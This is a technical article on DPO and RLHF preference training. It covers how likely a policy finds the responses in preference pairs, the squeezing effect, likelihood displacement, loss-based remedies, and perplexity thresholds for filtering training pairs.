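# Keeping preference training data within the policy's likelihood range

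## Preference pairs and how likely a policy finds them

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, in most cases, to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or, often, another language model judge which is better, and use the judgements to shift the model towards the better kind of answer. When people do the judging, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

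Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses an action in a given situation. In preference training, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so for each prompt the policy is a probability distribution over every response the model could write.

A preference pair can contain two responses that the policy would almost never produce. A person or a much larger model may have written them, and the judgement between them can still be sound. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and traced much of the difference between competing training sets to how likely the responses were under the policy. One remedy is to compute each response's likelihood under the policy and drop the pair if either falls below a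 cut-off.

### What a pair contains

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a simple example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Lambert ran OpenAI's GPT-4.5-Preview once with this constraint in the prompt and once without it. The first poem, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows the constraint throughout, while the second opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it. The training pair combines the prompt that includes the constraint with both poems, the first marked as chosen and the second as rejected.

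The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. Lambert points out that both can be wrong and the model can still learn from the comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists several sources of rejected responses, including the same policy, an earlier saved copy of it, a generator built to produce bad answers, and human writers. The same text warns that the data may teach only coarse habits of format and refusal if every rejected response is obviously bad. If the two responses are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

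### Fitting a reward model

The older use of such pairs is to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To get from "this one is better" to a number, researchers need an assumption about how judgements arise, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

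$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two responses to the same prompt, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their scores. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

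The training loss follows directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define it as an average over all the pairs in the dataset, to which each pair contributes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $r_\phi$ the score from the reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\phi$. If the reward model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31; if it puts it one point behind, 1.31. Training lowers the average by pushing the two scores apart in the right direction.

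The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Circular preferences break this rule, but so do preferences that follow a consistent ranking with percentages that don't fit. A bigger network does not help in either case.

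With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's responses $y$ to them. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of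 the penalty on this divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it as a guard against extreme overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls.

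In this first use, the preference pairs train only the reward model. The policy then learns from responses it writes itself during training.

### How a model scores text it did not write

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

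$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula requires the model to have made the draws. Feed it the prompt and somebody else's response, and at each position read off the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. A single pass through the network yields all of them.

If a policy gives the four tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole response is their product, 0.036. Such products shrink very fast, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a log-likelihood of −3.3. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, −0.83. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that figure, about 2.3, and can be read as the uncertainty of choosing among 2.3 equally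 likely tokens at each step. If an outside writer had used a strange third word with a probability of 0.0001, the log-likelihood would drop to −12.4 and the perplexity would rise to about 22, even with the other three probabilities unchanged.

A response's probability depends on its length as well as on how unlikely its tokens are. If every token has a probability of one half, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and a response of 200 tokens has one of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Perplexity is 2 in both cases. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the unnormalised sum of token log-probabilities. Implementations must also be consistent about which tokens they count. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen succeeded, states the usual convention that the sum includes every response token, including the end-of-response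 marker, and excludes the prompt and any padding.

The last layer of these models is a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so every possible response to every prompt has a probability above zero, as Ackermann and colleagues note. Saying that a policy would never write a response therefore means that the response is very unlikely.

### Direct preference optimization

The second use of preference pairs does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result about the KL-regularised objective above. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises it is

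$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

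$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ with the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for short. Putting it in the place of $r_\phi$ in the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. It is again an average over the pairs, and each pair contributes

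$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Developers adopted DPO quickly because it needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling during training. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

The loss rewards a change relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −40 and the rejected one −30, and that training moves the policy to −38 and −33. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the loss has gone down, but the policy still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. Moving from the reference to −42 and −36 would also lower the loss, although both responses would become less likely. Wills and colleagues note that, in general, success on the DPO objective does not imply that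 the preferred response becomes the more likely one, and does not by itself establish that the policy now writes better answers.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows how strongly the reference policy influences the result. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose log-likelihood under the reference policy is 100 below a competitor's needs ten more points of reward to be equally likely under $\pi^*$. Under Bradley-Terry, a ten-point advantage means that judges prefer the response more than 99.99% of the time. A log-likelihood difference of 100 is not unusual for texts a few hundred tokens long.

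### On-policy and off-policy

In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, and it becomes off-policy as soon as an update changes the policy. Work on preference training uses the terms more loosely. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls responses on-policy only if the model samples them during training, and counts a fixed, ready-made dataset as off-policy. Lambert describes a looser usage, in which responses are on-policy if they come from the current family of models.

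Yang and colleagues change the criterion altogether. They reason that fine-tuning does not shift a language model's sampling probabilities very much, and so define a response as on-policy if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. (Their version also conditions on an image.) Under this definition it no longer matters who produced the text. A sentence from a human expert is on-policy if the reference policy could plausibly have written it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, another method for image-reading models, adopt the same definition. It is the idea on which likelihood filtering rests, though the definition attaches no number to $\epsilon$, and the arithmetic above suggests that no single value on the raw probability could serve both a one-line answer and an essay.

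So the same word now covers two properties, the source of a response and its probability. It is clearer to use "on-policy" and "off-policy" only for the source, and to describe a response as inside or outside the policy's likelihood range when discussing probability. In theoretical work, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) already uses separate symbols for the distribution that supplies the responses, the reference policy and the trained policy, and studies how the first two affect the third.

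### Author, likelihood and quality

Who wrote a response, how likely the policy is to produce it, and how good it is are separate properties, as the goldfish poems show. If the policy in training is GPT-4.5-Preview, it wrote both poems. But it wrote the rejected poem for a prompt without the constraint, and the training pair attaches that poem to the prompt with the constraint. A model that usually obeys such instructions would give the opening word "In" very little probability there, so the rejected poem is unlikely even though the policy wrote it. If the policy is instead a small model that tends to ignore constraints, it wrote neither poem, and the rejected one may well be the likelier of the two because it doesn't require a run of words beginning with g. The chosen poem is better in both cases.

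Zhang and colleagues make the chosen response by showing the reference policy an image and an enlarged crop of the relevant region, with a specially written prompt. They make the rejected response by obscuring part of that region. They call both responses on-policy by definition because the model wrote all of the text, but they still check the perplexity of each and discard pairs that exceed a threshold. This check is sensible because some of the text came from richer inputs than the original image and question.

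The more likely response in a pair can also be the worse one. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a term to the DPO loss that applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Such rejected responses include the model's own confident mistakes, which are presumably what a developer most wants to train away. On-policy responses are not necessarily good either. *Q-Reflector* samples both responses in each pair from the model being trained and sorts them by whether the final verdict is correct, but the paper warns that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

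*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) varied the likelihood of responses while holding their source model fixed. The researchers drew eight candidate responses per prompt from each of several source models, over 24,248 prompts, and scored them by length-normalised log-likelihood under the reference policy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. From each source's candidates they then built three datasets: one favouring high-likelihood responses, one favouring low-likelihood responses, and one selected without regard to likelihood. Any difference between models trained on the same source's datasets therefore reflects which responses were selected.

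Most preference datasets don't make this distinction. According to Lambert, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, were both trained on pairs whose chosen response came from Qwen 3 32B and whose rejected response came from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Neither response came from the model being trained, but that doesn't establish how likely that model was to produce them.

In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that the reference policy generates both responses in each pair and people then label them. They add that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, but not the rejected ones, to narrow the mismatch between the policy and the data.

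Neither loss function would reveal a mismatch between the preference pairs and the policy. The reward-model loss doesn't include the policy. The DPO loss includes the policy and the reference model, but only as a ratio of their likelihoods. The two models are identical at the start of training, so a response with a log-likelihood of −400 begins with an implicit reward of zero, as does one at −40. The labels record only which response in each pair is better, so they can all be correct even if the policy would almost never have produced the responses.

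## What unlikely pairs do to direct preference optimization

Unlikely responses affect DPO training through the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each update to the policy's parameters.

### The gradient

Let $u$ be the margin of a pair: the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The pair contributes $-\log\sigma(u)$ to the loss, and the slope of that function is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is frozen, so the margin changes only through the policy's two log-likelihoods, each multiplied by $\beta$. Together these give the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, here for a single pair:

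$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Because training moves the parameters against the gradient, the bracket pushes the log-likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The sigmoid in front of the bracket is the pair's weight, which multiplies both pushes. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit rewards still rank incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

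Every implicit reward is zero before the first update, so every pair starts with a weight of one half, however likely its responses are. After that, the weight depends only on how far the two log-likelihoods have moved, not on where they started.

### A chosen response out of reach

Suppose a chosen response of 40 tokens has a log-likelihood of −200 under the policy, which is −5 per token, or a perplexity of about 148. Training then raises its log-likelihood to −150 and leaves that of the rejected response unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward of the chosen response is now 0.1 × 50 = 5. The pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to $\sigma(-5)$, about 0.007, and its contribution to the loss from 0.69 to 0.007, so further training on this pair will change very little.

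The chosen response is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely as before, but its probability is still only $7 \times 10^{-66}$, so in practice the policy never writes it. If the policy's own 40-token answers have log-likelihoods around −40, the chosen response's log-likelihood would have to rise by another 110 to match them, and by then the weight would be about one ten-millionth.

Under the same settings, a chosen response that starts at −40 does much better, because a rise of 37 takes it to −3, where the policy writes it about one time in twenty and the weight is still 0.024. A smaller $\beta$ would help the unlikely response. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the rise from −200 to −150 gives an implicit reward of only 0.5 and leaves the weight at 0.38. But a smaller $\beta$ would also weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference policy for every other response.

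The policy may still learn something from the pair. Developers usually want a model to learn what made the chosen response better rather than recite it word for word, and an update on one text also changes the probabilities of similar texts. The example shows only that a low loss on a pair is not evidence that the policy has become likely to generate the chosen response.

### Does the KL penalty block learning?

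Yang et al. and Zhang et al. make the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn a chosen response far outside the reference policy's range, and they give two reasons.

The KL penalty makes it hard, but not impossible, for a policy to learn a response that is very unlikely under the reference policy. If the policy gives a response some positive probability while the reference policy's probability for it tends to zero, the KL divergence tends to infinity. Yang and colleagues conclude that no policy trained on the KL-regularised objective can learn such a response, and Zhang and colleagues call it "mathematically impossible". The limit is correct, but a softmax never outputs zero, so the actual penalty is finite. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a log-likelihood of −200. Raising its probability to 1%, and scaling everything else down in proportion, produces a KL divergence of 1.9, which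 is a penalty of about 0.2 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. Raising it to one half produces a penalty of about ten points, which a large enough reward would still outweigh.

The KL divergence also can't explain why training stalled in the example above. Each response's term in the divergence is multiplied by the policy's probability for that response, so the move from −200 to −150 adds practically nothing to the divergence. DPO doesn't compute the KL penalty either. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C2-DPO* that the same loss follows from a problem that penalises only the responses in the dataset. When they trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a larger $\beta$ still kept the policy closer to the reference.

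The second reason is a vanishing gradient. Zhang and colleagues let the reference policy's probability of the chosen response go to zero, which sends the implicit reward to infinity and the gradient's weight to zero. But this holds the policy's own probability fixed. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 however unlikely the response is.

Yang and colleagues grant that the weight is one half before the first update, but argue that a single step makes the implicit reward so large that the weight collapses. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight below 0.01 requires the margin's log-ratio to change by 46, and to do that in one update would take an extraordinarily large step. For comparison, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trained small language models to imitate the chosen responses directly, and the average log-likelihood of those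 responses rose from −130 to −90 over several epochs (passes through the data) of about 1,250 updates each.

Off-policy learning is possible, but it is slow and tends to stop early. The push on a token's log-probability is nearly at full strength when the token is unlikely and fades as its probability approaches 1, so a very unlikely response can gain log-likelihood quickly. These gains shrink the pair's weight toward zero without changing what the policy writes. The regularised objective also penalises moving much probability to such a response.

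### Pushing down an unlikely response

Because the starting weights are equal, the downward push on a rejected response begins with the same weight whether the policy writes that response often or almost never.

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The softmax computes these from three scores, called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the third token's log-probability with respect to the logits is (−0.70, −0.29, 0.99). Each entry is minus that token's probability, with one added for the third token. A unit step against this gradient adds 0.70 to the first logit, adds 0.29 to the second and subtracts 0.99 from the third. Among the other tokens, the likelier a token is, the more its logit rises. The table shows the probabilities after this step and after a step against the first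 token instead.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| After a step against the third | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| After a step against the first | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.011 |

The third token had almost no probability to lose, so about nine tenths of the first token's 0.083 gain came from the second token, which no label concerned. If the second token began a good answer, that answer is now less likely. The step against the first token lowered that token's probability and raised both alternatives, as one would hope.

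For a small step against token $y$, another token $i$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens, including $y$. In the example the right-hand side is 0.56 for a step against the third token, so only the first clears it. For a step against the first token it is −0.13, and everything clears it. A peaked distribution raises the bar because its sum of squares is large, and an unlikely $y$ subtracts little from that sum. With a uniform distribution the bar is zero, and all the other tokens gain.

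Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression, the simplest model with a softmax output, that a downward push always lowers the probability of its target and raises that of the most likely other label. Their analysis also shows that the effect is stronger when the distribution is peaked and when the target is unlikely, as in the rule above. Language models usually concentrate their probability on a handful of next tokens, so the distribution is often already peaked.

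Their proof leaves out the upward push on the chosen response, which can cancel the squeeze. Suppose the second token is the chosen one and the third the rejected one, at the same position after the same words. The terms that the two gradients share cancel, so the second logit rises by one, the third falls by one, and the first doesn't change. The second token's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.53. In this simple setting, the chosen token's probability can't fall. But two responses usually diverge after a few words, and from then on their tokens follow different text. The rejected tokens are then pushed down with no upward push in the same context to cancel the squeeze.

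### The squeezing effect in language models

To look for the effect in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained six small models: four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-likelihoods of many responses during training, including the original pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences.

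The margin between the chosen and rejected responses grew throughout DPO, as the loss requires. The chosen response gained likelihood at first and then lost it, though more slowly than the rejected one. Rephrasings of the chosen response also lost likelihood more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, so the preference did spread to texts outside the dataset. But every kind of response tracked ended up less likely than before.

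To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland went through each chosen response and took the policy's most likely next token at every position. The average log-likelihood of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Each token is predicted from the dataset's response and not from the previous top tokens, so the sequences are not quite what the policy would generate. Still, the rise shows probability collecting on tokens that were already most likely under the policy. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

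Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO made the later decline faster, and more epochs made it faster still. This complicates the original DPO paper's advice to fit the reference policy to the chosen responses when the model that generated the dataset is unavailable. Such fine-tuning makes the chosen responses more likely, but it also makes the policy's distribution more peaked.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and rejected responses before running DPO. This makes the rejected response likely enough that DPO's downward push takes probability from it and not from neighbouring responses. Under this recipe, other responses lost likelihood more slowly, and the log-likelihood of the most likely tokens dropped when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on chosen responses alone. After both models had four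 epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the judge and on when training stops.

Later work also attributes the problem to very unlikely rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The DPO weight shrinks for such pairs, but often not enough to suppress the downward push on the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that lowering the likelihood of rejected responses is a normal part of preference learning and becomes harmful only once they are extremely unlikely. Training itself can make a response that unlikely, so a likelihood check before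 training can remove only the pairs whose rejected response is already extremely unlikely.

On-policy sampling doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses at every iteration, and still finds it useful to score tokens before each update to identify harmful ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the data. It traces squeezing to downward pushes that grow rapidly along directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes using sharpness-aware minimization, an existing training method that discourages such curvature.

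### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that a chosen response often loses probability even when both pushes act at the same position, where it can only gain in the three-token example. Squeezing doesn't explain this loss, only how a push on one text can damage others.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses even as the loss goes down. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The squeezing effect is one possible cause of displacement, though some papers use the two terms interchangeably.

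Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment uses one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contains a statement, and the model must say whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred answers, then ran DPO, each time on one of ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some cases were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", it moved almost all of its probability from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or spacing.

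In these runs the preferred token was very likely before DPO began. An unlikely chosen response therefore can't be the cause.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. An update that favours one token over another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference between their unembeddings, which shifts the logits of every token.

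Suppose, for simplicity, that the hidden embedding is a single number and so is each token's unembedding: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by an amount proportional to −2 − (−3) = 1. If it moves by exactly 1, the logit of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 3, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but it also makes "Yes" more likely. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and training also updates their unembeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster the more its unembedding aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

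For longer responses the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters as well. From this result they derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the positions of the chosen and the rejected response. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a subset, the more its chosen responses lost likelihood, and at the low end they gained. Ranking the pairs by the number of edits between the two texts predicted nothing of the kind.

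Their safety experiment shows the practical danger. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most unsafe requests, and the training was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

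All of these pairs were on-policy, so a likelihood threshold would presumably have kept most of the ones that caused harm. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labeled responses to the same benchmark from a range of other models, and those pairs caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. The comparison changes several things at once, and a response from another model isn't necessarily unlikely under the policy. Still, it is strong evidence that distance from the policy isn't the only source of harm.

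Keeping only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term for the chosen responses to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Filtering worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the drop returned when it kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is a severe cut, although the figure comes from a dataset in which most pairs compared one refusal with another.

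### Why the loss lets both probabilities fall

Embeddings and softmax outputs explain how a particular update goes wrong. Several papers ask why the DPO loss doesn't correct it afterwards.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, start from how much each response can change the margin, which is the difference in log-likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 adds only 0.92 to the margin. Lowering the rejected response's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6, and lowering it further can increase the margin without limit. The policy can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by lowering only the rejected response's probability, with the chosen response at any fixed positive probability.

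*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) proves that the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and those of the chosen responses stay above zero. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Nearly all of the probability may then end up on responses that appear nowhere in the data. This happens because each pair usually has only one label, so the observed preference rate is 100%, which requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a solution but doesn't remove it.

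The problem that Asadi and colleagues use to derive the DPO loss gives a reason why probability might actively leave the dataset. It charges a penalty on the responses in the dataset and none on the rest. For a response $y$ in the dataset, the optimum has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-m}{\beta}-1\Big)$$

where $m$ is at least as large as the highest reward available outside the dataset. Any response in the dataset that doesn't beat that reward must fall to $1/e$ of its reference probability or below, which is about 37%. This applies to chosen and rejected responses alike. With two responses in the dataset and countless others outside it, some outside response will usually have a reward at least as high. The terms $m$ and −1 cancel in the difference between two responses, and this is how the ordinary DPO loss comes out at the end.

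The same loss also follows from the original objective, whose optimum doesn't have this property, so the lemma can't prove that DPO must lower the likelihood of both responses. Like the theorem of Fisch and colleagues, the lemma shows that the loss is compatible with a bad outcome. Whether training leads to that outcome depends on how an update to one response affects other responses, which the experiments measure.

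Some decline in the log-likelihood of training responses is unavoidable even with perfectly on-policy data. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument for this from later work by Rafailov and others. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Once the policy differs from its reference, those responses must therefore become less likely on average. The argument applies to chosen and rejected responses together, and to the chosen ones alone only if the reference policy has already learned to match their distribution. A modest fall in log-likelihood therefore doesn't prove that training did damage, which depends on which responses become more likely.

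### Remedies that change the loss

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the margin. In the loss, they replace the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so the rejected response can add at most 0.69 to the difference in log-likelihood, and any further progress has to come from the chosen response. For a single pair whose loss never rises during training, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability.

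Fisch and colleagues give training a finite target. They first fit a separate reward model to the preferences, then train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for the two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, training on that pair is complete when the log-ratio has moved by 20. Because the reward model may be wrong, a more cautious version optimises against a family of plausible reward models. They report results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and better results on biased data.

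Asadi and colleagues keep the DPO loss but constrain how much probability can move between the chosen and the rejected response. They report better scores than plain DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, in tests on two datasets and three models of up to 13 billion parameters. *MaPPO* uses prior knowledge about the responses to reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected one.

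These methods address the fall in the chosen response's probability, but they do little for a chosen response that was very unlikely to begin with. For the response with a log-probability of −200, the floor in Bounded-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ is −200.7. Matching a two-point reward gap would raise the response's log-probability to −180 at most, if the rejected response's log-probability stayed the same.

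A supervised term for the chosen response does better on this count because its push doesn't fade as the margin grows. But Cho and colleagues point out that at the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and a supervised coefficient of 1, this push is at least ten times as strong as DPO's on the same response. Training on the chosen response is then mostly imitation, and they warn that it can move the policy far from its reference.

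## Setting likelihood thresholds on both responses

A likelihood filter removes unlikely pairs before training starts, whereas changing the loss leaves them in the training set. The filter requires one pass through the policy for each response.

### The procedure

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, give a clear version for text. Their team kept releasing new versions of its chat model, and paying people to label fresh responses from each version was too expensive, so they looked for a way to reuse older pairs and public ones. Their procedure has five steps:

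1. Sample responses from the current policy and compute the perplexity of each one under that policy.
2. For each type of task, such as summarising or translating, take the 95th percentile of these perplexities as the cut-off.
3. Compute the perplexity of both responses in every candidate pair under the same policy.
4. Keep a pair only if both perplexities are below the cut-off for its task type.
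5. Balance the surviving pairs so that no task type has more than twice as many as another.

For a pair of task type $k$ with cut-off $\tau_k$, the condition in step 4 is

$$\max\big(\mathrm{PPL}(y_w\mid x),\ \mathrm{PPL}(y_l\mid x)\big) < \tau_k$$

*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the same kind of filter for DPO data and also suggests the 95th percentile.

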